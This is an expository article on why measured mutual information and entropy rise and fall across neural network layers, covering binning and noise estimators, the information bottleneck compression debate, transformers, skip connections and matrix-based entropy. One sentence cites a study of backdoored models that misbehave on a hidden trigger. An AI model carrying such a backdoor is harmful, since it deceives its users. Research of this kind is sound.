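If every layer of a network gives different inputs different activations, the exact information the layers carry about the input, $I(X;T)$, is the same at every depth. Published curves of this quantity still rise and fall because researchers usually sort the activations into bins or add random noise to them before measuring. Both methods make inputs hard or impossible to tell apart if their activations lie close together. The measured value therefore rises when a layer moves activations apart and falls when a layer moves them together, even if the layer loses no information.

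### Binning

Suppose the input is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with equal probability. The first layer passes it on unchanged, the second multiplies it by 10, and the third divides it by 10. A researcher bins the outputs of all three layers into cells of width 1.

| Layer | Activations | Cell numbers | Binned entropy | True entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
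| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Third | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The first two layers form a Markov chain, $X \to T_1 \to T_2$. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the numbers of the cells that $T_1$ and $T_2$ fall in. The data processing inequality would guarantee $I(X;B_1) \ge I(X;B_2)$ only if $X \to B_1 \to B_2$ were also a Markov chain, which would require $I(X;B_2 \mid B_1)$ to be zero. But it is 2 bits, because $B_1$ is always 0 while $X$ determines $B_2$.

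The chain $X \to T_1 \to T_2 \to B_2$ does hold, so $I(X;B_2) \le I(X;T_1)$. The binned value at a later layer can't exceed the true information at an earlier layer, but it can exceed the earlier layer's binned value. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) make the same point about measurements with added noise in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*.

Binned entropy can also rise without any stretching. Suppose the second layer has three units, which compute $x + 0.65$, $x + 0.75$ and $x + 0.85$. The input 0.1 leaves all three units in cell 0. The input 0.2 moves one unit into cell 1, 0.3 moves two, and 0.4 moves all three. The four inputs produce four different patterns, so the binned entropy is 2 bits. No unit spreads its values further apart, but each unit crosses the cell boundary at a different input. This helps explain why a wide layer often has higher binned entropy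 than a narrow layer before it.

### Added noise

Let $X$ now be a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first layer again passes it on unchanged and the second multiplies it by 10. The true information is infinite at both layers. To get a finite number, the researcher adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to a copy of each layer's activations, without changing the network itself. For a Gaussian signal with variance $s^2$ and Gaussian noise with variance $n^2$, the information is

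$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{n^2}\right).$$

At the first layer, the signal and the noise both have variance 1, which gives 0.5 bits. At the second, the signal's variance is 100 and the noise's is still 1, which gives 3.33 bits.

The result is different if the noise is part of the forward pass, so that the second layer receives the noisy output of the first. With $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for the noise at the two layers, the second layer's state is

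$$10(X + Z_1) + Z_2 = 10X + 10Z_1 + Z_2.$$

The multiplication amplifies the earlier noise along with the signal. The signal's variance is 100 and the total noise variance is 101, so the information falls slightly, from 0.5 bits to 0.496. The noisy layers form a Markov chain, so the data processing inequality applies to them.

| Where the noise is | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the measurement | 0.5 bits | 3.33 bits |
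| In the forward pass | 0.5 bits | 0.496 bits |

Saxe and colleagues use a similar example to show that networks with identical outputs can have different measured values. One network multiplies its input by 10 and then by 1/10, and the other multiplies it by 1 twice. With unit noise in the measurement, the hidden layer's measured value is 3.33 bits in the first network and 0.5 bits in the second.

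For a real dataset, a common version of the method (kernel density estimation) places a small Gaussian cloud around each input's activations and works out how much the clouds overlap. With $P$ equally likely inputs, activations $h_i$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the information is at most

$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_i \log_2\left[\frac{1}{P}\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

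This formula depends on the network only through the distances between activations. If all the activations coincide, every exponential is 1 and the result is 0. If they are all far apart compared with $\sigma$, only the terms with $i = j$ matter and the result is $\log_2 P$. For the inputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and $\sigma = 1$, the formula gives 0.02 bits. Multiplying the inputs by 10 raises this to 0.98 bits, and multiplying by 100 raises it to 2 bits.

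### The dispute over compression

Most of the evidence on these estimators comes from a dispute about training. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that networks learn in two phases. Their networks sorted 4,096 patterns into two classes. Each pattern set 12 points on a sphere to on or off, and rotating the sphere did not change the correct class. The layers' information about the label, estimated by binning, rose during the first few hundred epochs, and their information about the input, estimated the same way, fell over the thousands of epochs that followed.

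Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each weight update from a small batch of examples. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also removed a good deal of label information.

A compression phase is a change over training, so it cannot contradict the data processing inequality, which compares layers at a single epoch. But training also stretches and squeezes activations, so the estimators can produce spurious changes over training, as they do from layer to layer.

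In the 2017 graphs, deeper layers had lower values than shallower ones. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that the inequality does not guarantee this order for binned values. Each layer was narrower than the one before, which probably contributed to this order.

In the first version of their paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reran the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they used 100 equal bins reaching up to the largest activation during training. In the ReLU layers, information about the input only rose. A larger network trained on MNIST, measured with added noise, showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU.

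They explained the contrast with a single unit that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight $w$ and applies tanh. The unit's output falls into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. When $w$ is small, the outputs are near zero and occupy few bins. As $w$ grows, they spread over more bins and the binned entropy rises. When $w$ is very large, nearly all the outputs land in the two end bins and the entropy falls to about 1 bit. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the unit seems first to gain information and then to compress it. Yet in exact arithmetic the unit loses no information at any positive $w$. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the rest spread without limit as $w$ grows, so the binned entropy keeps rising.

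In the training runs that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted for networks with binary units, the information about the input was highest at the first epoch. They suggest that small random weights already give a binary network varied patterns, whereas in an ordinary network such weights produce small activations that fall into only a few bins. If so, much of the early rise in information about the input in ordinary networks comes from the binning.

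Saxe and colleagues also changed the bins but kept the same tanh network and training. They spaced the bins equally in each unit's weighted input instead of its output, which put many narrow output bins near −1 and 1. Most layers then showed no compression. The measured values also broke the order that the data processing inequality sets for successive layers, which the paper attributes to applying the bins only in the analysis. With bins as fine as the computer's precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the last and smallest layers fell, near the very end of training, because of rounding near the limits of tanh.

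Experiments also contradicted the other claims. Networks trained on all the examples at once, instead of in random batches, compressed just as much. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns compressed even though it overfitted, and some linear networks (networks without activation functions) generalized well without compressing. According to the abstract of the paper's 2019 version, the original claims "reflect assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information metric".

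Saxe and colleagues found something closer to the compression that the theory describes when they gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. The layer's information about the irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell, while its total information about the input showed no compression. The fall happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. This measurement also used added noise, so it shows that the irrelevant inputs came to influence the activations less, but it does not show that an exact observer could no longer recover them.

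### Bins that adapt to each layer

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to using one set of bins for a whole ReLU network. The largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If the bins cover the largest value from any layer or epoch, all the activations of a layer with small values may land in the lowest bin, as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 did above.

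An alternative binning method sets new bin boundaries for each layer and epoch, so that every bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. With four such bins, the activations 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have 2 bits of entropy both before and after a layer multiplies them by 10.

Among 50 trained ReLU networks that differed only in their random initial weights, some compressed and then gained information, some only gained it, and some hardly changed, so the average was nearly flat. Networks using any of several other activation functions without an upper limit did compress on average, as did ReLU networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Accuracy on new data correlated significantly with compression in the final layer but not in the hidden layers.

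Adaptive bins correct for differences in scale but do not restore the data processing inequality. Suppose a layer has one unit with the equally likely outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the researcher uses two bins. The boundary lies between 2 and 3, and the binned entropy is 1 bit. The next layer has two units, which compute $x$ and $x + 2$. The distinct values across both units are 1 to 6, so the boundary moves to between 3 and 4. The four inputs now give the bin patterns (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which have 1.5 bits of entropy, half a bit more than in the first layer.

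Chelombiev and colleagues also adapted the noise method by making the variance of the noise proportional to the layer's largest activation. As described, this only partly corrects for scale. Multiplying activations by 10 multiplies their variance by 100 but the noise variance by only 10. In the Gaussian example, the estimate would rise from 0.5 bits to 1.73 bits, compared with 3.33 bits if the noise were fixed.

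Despite the criticism, Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which Tishby supervised, still describes a fast phase of error reduction followed by a slow phase of compression.

### What the binned values track

Goldfeld and colleagues investigated what the falling curves measured, since the true information could not be falling. They started with the network from the 2017 report, which had 12 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units, and 2 outputs. Different bin widths produced very different curves for the same training run. With bins of width 0.0001, the estimates for all five hidden layers stayed close to the true value of 12 bits ($\ln 4096 \approx 8.3$ nats) for almost the whole run.

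They then added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and use, so that information really could fall from layer to layer. To check that these noisy networks resemble ordinary ones, they trained convolutional networks on MNIST with different amounts of noise and counted the errors on 10,000 test images.

| Network | Average number of errors |
|---|---|
| No noise | 50 |
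| Noise with standard deviation 0.05 | 50 |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 51 |
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 86 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 2,200 |

At the lower noise levels, the internal activations were also similar to those of the network without noise.

In a network with one noisy tanh unit, the information falls when the outputs for different inputs become too close to tell apart under the noise. The network's inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and it learns to separate 3 from the others. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output apart from the noise, and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the four outputs move apart. If they could all be told apart despite the noise, the information would be 2 bits. The outputs for −3, −1 and 1 then approach −1 one after another and merge under the noise. The information is 1.5 bits once two of them have merged and 0.81 bits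 once all three have. The measured information fell in two steps, around epochs 1,000 and 10,000.

With more noise, the unit's outputs for −3, −1 and 1 were indistinguishable throughout training. In this case, the information rose as the two classes separated and never fell. Whether compression appears can therefore depend on the noise level, even when the noise is part of the network.

The noisy version of the 2017 network behaved the same way. With noise of standard deviation 0.005, the information in the three-unit layer grew until about epoch 28, while the layer's activations spread out. It began to drop around epoch 80, when activations from the same class started to cluster. Later in training, tanh pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, and the information dropped further. Doubling the noise to 0.01 left only very mild compression, although the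 clusters still formed.

Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a constraint that kept the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of length 1. Few units reached the limits of tanh, no tight clusters formed, and the compression disappeared. The constrained network was 98% accurate on new patterns, compared with 97% for the one that compressed. The compressing network's test loss also began to rise around epoch 3,200, while the constrained network's did not. These are small differences on an artificial task, but they are evidence against the idea that good generalization requires compression.

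Networks without tanh can also lose information as their activations gather into clusters. This happened in a linear version of the network and in a tiny network with leaky ReLU units. These cases contradict Saxe and colleagues' general explanation that compression comes from activation functions with limits on both sides, but not their finding that tanh produces it.

The binned entropy rose and fell with the information in the noisy networks, although its values were different. Binned entropy is high when activations are spread over many bins, each with a small probability, and falls as they cluster into a few bins that hold most of the probability. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies were measuring clustering.

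Binned entropy is a limited measure even of clustering, because it ignores the labels. Suppose four inputs, two from each of two classes, fall into two bins. The entropy is 1 bit whether each class has its own bin or each bin holds one member of each class, but only the first arrangement helps a classifier. To see which kind of cluster was forming, Goldfeld and colleagues compared distances between inputs of the same class with distances between inputs of different classes.

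In a large layer, binned entropy may not detect clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues sorted an MNIST network's noise-free activations for 10,000 images into two bins per unit, one for negative values and zero and one for positive values. The entropy was close to $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.21$ nats at every hidden layer and every epoch, so nearly every image had its own pattern. Even the smallest hidden layer had 128 units, and therefore $2^{128}$ possible patterns. Yet the distances between activations showed clear clustering by class in the fully connected layers, and the binned entropy of most single units in the smallest hidden layer fell during training.

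### Is a blurred measurement still useful?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had argued for adding noise from the start. Exact mutual information does not change if someone shuffles the input patterns at random, so it cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one. Adding a little noise makes the measure depend on which patterns are close together, which matters for learning. Saxe and colleagues accept that a binned value can describe the complexity of a representation and might predict generalization. Goldfeld and colleagues recommend binned entropy as a way to track clustering that takes little compute.

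This is a good defence of the measurement but not of its usual name, $I(X;T)$, which can mislead readers into thinking that a rise from one layer to the next means the network has created information. The bin width is the researcher's choice, and a different width can turn a falling curve into a flat one. Labelling the graph "entropy of the activations in bins of width 0.07" would make that choice visible. Few readers would then misinterpret a rise, since layers can obviously move points apart.

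Blurring would also be a realistic model if later layers could not detect small differences, but in an ordinary network they often can, as the layer that multiplied by 10 showed. In a network with binary units, the clusters are permanent because later layers cannot recover the differences between inputs that share a pattern. Nothnagel and Geiger trained such a network on MNIST, and its last hidden layer ended with slightly more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. They infer that the layer had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit.

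### Too few samples

Sample size causes a separate problem. Like a counted entropy, the noise formula above can't exceed $\log_2 N$ for $N$ samples. Some versions of the 2017 task have a test set of about 800 samples, which is enough for only seven binary units by the rule that Nothnagel and Geiger use.

A small sample can hide a loss of entropy between layers, but it cannot make entropy appear to rise if the researcher counts exact activation patterns and uses the same inputs for every layer. The sampled inputs then form a probability distribution themselves, and each layer's pattern is a function of the previous layer's, so the counted entropies obey the inequality exactly. If the measured entropy still rises with depth, the cause must be something else, such as binning, a correction for sample size, or a part of the layer state that the researcher left out.

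Noise in the forward pass makes the true values obey the inequality, but researchers still have to estimate them. Goldfeld and colleagues use their knowledge of the noise distribution to make their estimator far more efficient than general methods, but the number of samples it needs still grows exponentially with the number of units. For an error of about 10% of the graph's scale in the small 2017 network, their theorem required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result. Because of estimation error, two estimated curves can cross slightly even when the true values are in the right order.

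### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on a single measurement method. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews conflicting studies of ReLU networks, some of which find no compression while others find it when part of the input is irrelevant to the task. It also describes an estimator that was designed for convolutional networks but did not scale to the widths of standard image classifiers. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains that getting finite values for a deterministic network generally requires an extra choice, such as a bin width or noise level.

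Even a perfect estimator of $I(X;T)$ would usually return a constant or infinity, so researchers who want values that vary and still obey the inequality have to change the network or choose a different quantity.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) studies models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the input. Because the rises and falls in binned values might be estimation errors, it adds Gaussian noise to the network itself, as Goldfeld and colleagues did. The inequality then holds for the true values, but those values describe the noisy model. The same weights without noise would again give a constant. The binary networks of Nothnagel and Geiger need no added noise, but reliable estimates are possible only for their smallest layers.

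*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* uses a different measure, defined on the network's inputs instead of on a particular layer's activations. Each training run therefore has one curve instead of one per layer. This avoids violations of the inequality, but the measure cannot show how information changes with depth.

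## When can part of a network gain information?

The data processing inequality applies to the whole state of a layer. A single neuron, token position or branch can gain information from the rest of the layer, so its entropy can rise with depth even if the measurement is exact.

In the four-input example, one ReLU unit computes $\max(0, X)$ and the other computes $\max(0, -X)$. Each has 1.5 bits of entropy. A unit in the next layer that subtracts the second from the first outputs $X$ itself, which has 2 bits. This is more than the entropy of either ReLU unit, but no more than their joint entropy.

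### Attention between token positions

In a transformer, attention moves information between token positions. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, which are independent fair bits. Before attention, the first position holds $a$ and the second holds $b$. In a decoder, the first position can attend only to itself, while the second can attend to both. If an attention head adds to each position the average of the values that position can attend to, the first position becomes $a + a = 2a$ and the second becomes $b + (a+b)/2$.

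| Tokens $a$, $b$ | Second position before | Second position after | Full state after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | (2, 0.5) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | (0, 1.5) |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | (2, 2) |

The second position has two equally likely values before attention and four afterwards, so its entropy rises from 1 bit to 2. The full state has four equally likely values at both stages, so its entropy stays at 2 bits. The proof of the inequality fails for the second position because its new value contains information about $a$ that its old value did not, which makes the term $I(X;Z \mid T)$ 1 bit instead of zero.

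A position's information about a label can rise in the same way. Let the label be whether the two tokens are equal. The token $b$ alone does not help predict the label, but after attention the second position holds 0 or 2 if the tokens are equal and 0.5 or 1.5 if they differ. That position's information about the label rises from 0 bits to 1, while the full state has 1 bit both before and after attention.

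No position can have more information about the prompt than the whole previous layer had. In a decoder, the first position receives nothing from the others, so its entropy cannot rise. The joint entropy of the first $k$ positions cannot rise either, because later positions never affect them. The last position can gain the most, since it is the only one that can receive information from the full prompt, as *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* points out.

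In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) measured a rise of this kind. They trained the same architecture on translation, next-word prediction and masked-word prediction (filling in words that the training process has hidden or replaced). At each layer, they sorted the states of individual positions into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a position's cluster gave about the token there. This information fell with depth in the next-word model, but in the masked-word model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. They note that the information in an entire layer could not recover this way, and suggest that the extra information came from other tokens in the context.

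That is plausible, since a word can often be predicted from its neighbours. But clustering makes the measurement less precise, just as binning does, so the position may never have lost the information about its token. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) found that the recovery disappears if the model is never trained to predict a token that it can already see. The model therefore learns the recovery for its training task, but this does not show where the information comes from.

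### Skip connections

Each block of a transformer adds its results to the existing state instead of replacing it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes a simplified block as two steps:

$$U = H + \text{Attention}(H), \qquad H' = U + \text{MLP}(U).$$

$H$ is the state before the block and $H'$ the state after it. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. The running total, which researchers call the residual stream, is the only channel through which the components pass information across layers and positions, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026).

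The output of a block, meaning the amount it adds to the stream, is a function of the stream but generally not of the previous block's output. Suppose the stream starts as 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The first block adds 4 if the value is at least 2, and the second adds twice the value it receives.

| Stage | Block output | Entropy of output | Residual stream | Entropy of stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
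| Start | none | none | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 bits |
| First block | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 1 bit | 0, 1, 6, 7 | 2 bits |
| Second block | 0, 2, 12, 14 | 2 bits | 0, 3, 18, 21 | 2 bits |

Entropy would double if measured on the block outputs. The residual stream is the right variable to track because each of its states is a function of the previous one.

A skip connection does not guarantee that the stream keeps its information. If a third block added the negative of whatever it received, the stream would be 0 for every input and all 2 bits would be lost.

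A U-Net, a network design common in medical imaging, shrinks an image and then enlarges it again, with skip connections that bypass many of the layers in between. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, trained a 23-layer U-Net to outline cell nuclei. Its skip connections ran from layers 1, 3, 5 and 7 to layers 20, 17, 14 and 11 respectively. Early in training, the measured information about both the input and the output rose at exactly the four layers where a skip connection arrives. The measurement used added noise, so stretching may have contributed to the rises, but their location suggests that the skip connections were responsible.

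Lee and Bajić used these measurements to predict which connections the network could do without. By about epoch 1,000, layer 17 already had as much information about the output as any layer reached, so the connection from layer 1 to layer 20 seemed unnecessary. A network trained without it reached its best accuracy between epochs 2,000 and 3,000, about as soon as the original. A network without the two longest connections needed about 8,000 epochs, and one without the three longest still hadn't caught up by epoch 10,000. Measuring part of a layer can therefore be useful, even though the inequality doesn't apply to it.

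### Choosing a set of activations that obeys the inequality

Restoring the Markov chain requires a set of activations at each depth that is enough to determine the set at the next depth. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* could treat each hidden layer "as a single multivariate variable" because its networks had no skip connections.

Between blocks of a transformer, the residual stream at all positions meets this condition. Partway through an MLP, the set must include both the MLP's hidden activations and the residual stream that will be added to its output. In the U-Net, the set between layers 7 and 11 consists of the current layer and the saved outputs of layers 1, 3, 5 and 7. The set no longer needs layer 7's output once layer 11 has used it, and from layer 20 onward the current layer is enough.

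When each layer is considered on its own, a residual connection can increase a layer's information and break the Markov chain, as *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) describes. The chain is restored if each state also includes the activations that the connection carries forward. The same reasoning applies to *D2RL* (2020), which proposes reinforcement learning networks that feed the original input into intermediate layers. If every state includes the input, every state has all $H(X)$ bits of information about it, so the data processing inequality holds with equality, although the paper presents these connections as overcoming it.

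### Noise from outside the input

So far the input has been the only source of chance. If a layer also depends on noise $N$, its state is a function of the pair $(X, N)$, so

$$H(T) \le H(X, N) \le H(X) + H(N).$$

With noise added, a layer's entropy can exceed the input's by at most the entropy of the noise. In the identity $H(T) = I(X;T) + H(T \mid X)$, the noise makes the last term nonzero. *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (2022) interprets this term as information from outside the input, such as noise.

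Dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, can raise $H(T)$ while lowering $I(X;T)$. Suppose a unit outputs 1 or 2 with equal probability, and dropout replaces the output with 0 half of the time. The result is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. Entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.5 bits, but only 0.5 bits of that is information about the input. The remaining bit reflects whether dropout zeroed the output. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, which makes the layer deterministic again.

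Fresh independent noise at each layer cannot raise $I(X;T)$, as with the coin toss discussed earlier, but reused noise can appear to. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) describes a system that sends a message bit $M$ over two connections. One carries a random bit $Z$, and the other carries 1 if $M$ and $Z$ differ and 0 if they match. Neither connection alone reveals anything about $M$, but the node that receives both can recover it. The message therefore seems to vanish and then reappear if we measure each connection separately. Together, the connections hold 1 bit about $M$ throughout, so the layer state must include any noise that a later layer will use again.

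### Sampled tokens

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which four tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A random draw from them has about 1.85 bits of entropy. The model then receives the chosen token as part of its next input, so the states computed from a long answer can have far more entropy than the prompt.

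The draw happens after the last layer, so it cannot explain a rise from one layer to the next within a single pass.

The random numbers usually come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output is a sample from a distribution unless someone fixes the algorithm's state, which makes the output a function of the inputs. Twenty truly random draws like the one above would add about 37 bits. But if the algorithm starts from a 32-bit seed and everything else is fixed, sampling can add at most 32 bits, however long the answer is.

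### Variation between runs on the same hardware

Even without sampling, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch changes with the number of requests arriving, and it affects how the GPU splits up its sums, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Horace He gave this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog. The post challenges the common explanation that the order of additions varies because the parts of a GPU finish their work in an unpredictable order. Most of the operations in a language model give identical results when repeated with the same inputs.

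In He's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions. When the operations added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this method and reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B. In 50 trials, the model produced up to 18 different outputs with ordinary settings but always just one in deterministic mode, which was about 34% slower on average.

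*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect inside three language models by running the same prompts in batches of 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved the state at the last prompt position by about 1% of its length. The first generated token changed for 2.1% of prompts, and the twentieth changed for 25%. In float32, no generated token changed.

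The batch size adds little entropy, even though changing it shifts nearly every state by 1%. With three equally likely batch sizes, each prompt has at most three possible states at any layer, so the batch size adds at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. This is the limit for the whole network, because the batch size is the same at every layer. If we count the batch size as part of the input, the network is deterministic again and the original bound applies. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the number and type of GPUs also affect a model's answers.

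### Weights as random variables

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two training runs produce different networks. A researcher studying training runs in general, rather than one finished network, has to treat the weights $W$ as random.

Suppose $X$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and training is equally likely to produce a weight of 1, 2, 3 or 4. The layer computes $T = WX$, which has eight equally likely values. $H(T)$ is 3 bits, although $H(X)$ is only 1. For anyone who knows the weight, $T$ has just two possible values and 1 bit of entropy. In general, if the input is independent of the weights,

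$$H(T \mid W) \le H(X).$$

Random weights can also add information about a label, because they depend on the training data. Suppose $X$ is a fair bit, and an unknown rule makes the label either equal to $X$ or its opposite, with equal probability. $X$ alone doesn't help predict the label. One labelled example reveals the rule, which training stores in a weight. The network's first layer passes $X$ on unchanged, and its second layer flips $X$ if the stored rule is "opposite", so the second layer's output equals the label.

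| Information about the label | Weights unknown | Weights given |
|---|---|---|
| In the first layer | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| In the second layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When the weights are unknown, information about the label increases from one layer to the next. The extra bit comes from the training example, which was used to set the weights and so to choose the function the network computes. If the weights are known, the first layer already determines the label, and the data processing inequality holds.

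The same distinction came up in the online discussion of reversible networks mentioned earlier, where one participant replied that the key question is "mutual information of what, with what, given what?" One example was a deterministic network's outputs on two different prompts. If the weights are given, both outputs are fixed, so they share no information. If only the training data are given, the first output is evidence about which weights training produced, and therefore about the second output.

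The person who started the discussion preferred to consider only weights close to those of the trained network. They doubted that averaging over training runs would help in studying a particular network, because two activations connected by a certain mechanism in one network might not be connected that way in another. Considering only nearby weights can give useful measures of how robust a mechanism is, but whether entropy rises through the layers of one trained network is a different question, because there the weights are fixed and only the input is random.

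## Which other quantities called entropy change across layers?

For a fixed prompt, each layer of a deterministic network has only one possible state, so its entropy is zero. Researchers plot other quantities called entropy that are well above zero for a single prompt and that rise and fall between layers. These quantities average over something other than the possible inputs.

### Matrix-based entropy

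In Goel and colleagues' measurements of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, matrix-based entropy drops after the first layer and then climbs. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012) introduced this measure in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* to compute an entropy-like number directly from data, without estimating the underlying probability distribution.

In the version common for language models, we put $n$ activation vectors into a matrix $Z$, one per row. The matrix $K = ZZ^\top$ then holds the dot product of every pair of vectors. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares that add up to 1, and these shares take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

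$$S = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

$S$ is an average over directions, each weighted by the vectors' squared length along it. It is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions and low when most of their squared length lies along a few.

For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$,

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

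the eigenvalues are $1+c$ and $1-c$, so the shares are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$. At $c = 0.9$ they are 0.95 and 0.05, which gives 0.29 bits. The last column of the table shows the entropy of the layer state if the two vectors come from two equally likely inputs.

| Cosine similarity | Matrix-based entropy | Entropy of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |
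| 0 (perpendicular) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| −1 (opposite) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Two opposite unit vectors are as easy to tell apart as unit vectors can be, but their matrix-based entropy is zero because they lie on a single line.

The data processing inequality doesn't prevent $S$ from rising, because an invertible layer can turn two vectors at cosine 0.9 into perpendicular ones, and another can turn them back. The inequality implies only a loose upper bound. For the full layer states of a set of prompts, $S$ is at most $\log_2$ of the number of distinct states, and no layer can increase that number.

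### The dip in the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues applied the measure to language models in two ways. They computed "prompt entropy" from the vectors at all the token positions in one prompt. For "dataset entropy", they averaged the token vectors within each prompt and compared the averages across prompts.

On Wikipedia text, prompt entropy fell strongly in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of decoder-only transformers. It stayed high throughout BERT, a transformer in which every position can attend to the whole text. In Mamba, which reads text through a running state instead of attention, it varied less across layers than in Pythia. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper dips, and the dip in the 410-million-parameter model deepened during training. An image model trained to predict the next patch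 of a picture had a similar dip, which led Skean and colleagues to attribute the dips to next-item prediction.

They interpret the dip as compression, in which the middle layers filter out information. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a more specific cause. Many models place a special marker at the start of every prompt. In the middle layers, the vector at that position can grow to a thousand or more times its earlier length, and it then accounts for almost all the squared length in $Z$.

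Suppose a prompt has 101 token vectors, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The 101 shares are equal, so $S = \log_2 101 \approx 6.66$ bits. If a layer multiplies only the first vector by 100, that vector's share becomes 99% and $S$ falls to 0.15 bits. The other 100 vectors are unchanged, and dividing the first by 100 restores it.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest eigenvalue is at least $M + \alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. When $M$ is far larger than $R$, the largest eigenvalue's share of the total is close to 1, so $S$ is close to zero. In Pythia-410M, the resulting upper limit on entropy nearly matched the measured values in the middle layers.

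They also tested the cause directly by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the marker's vector in Llama-3-8B. The vector no longer grew, and the measured entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models, the vector lengthens in several stages, and the dip disappeared only when the researchers blocked every stage. Entropy rises again later because the other tokens' vectors grow near the end of the network, until the marker's vector is less than ten times as long as theirs.

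In a decoder, the first position receives no input from later positions, so the marker's state is the same for every prompt. Much of the dip therefore comes from a vector that carries no information about the prompt.

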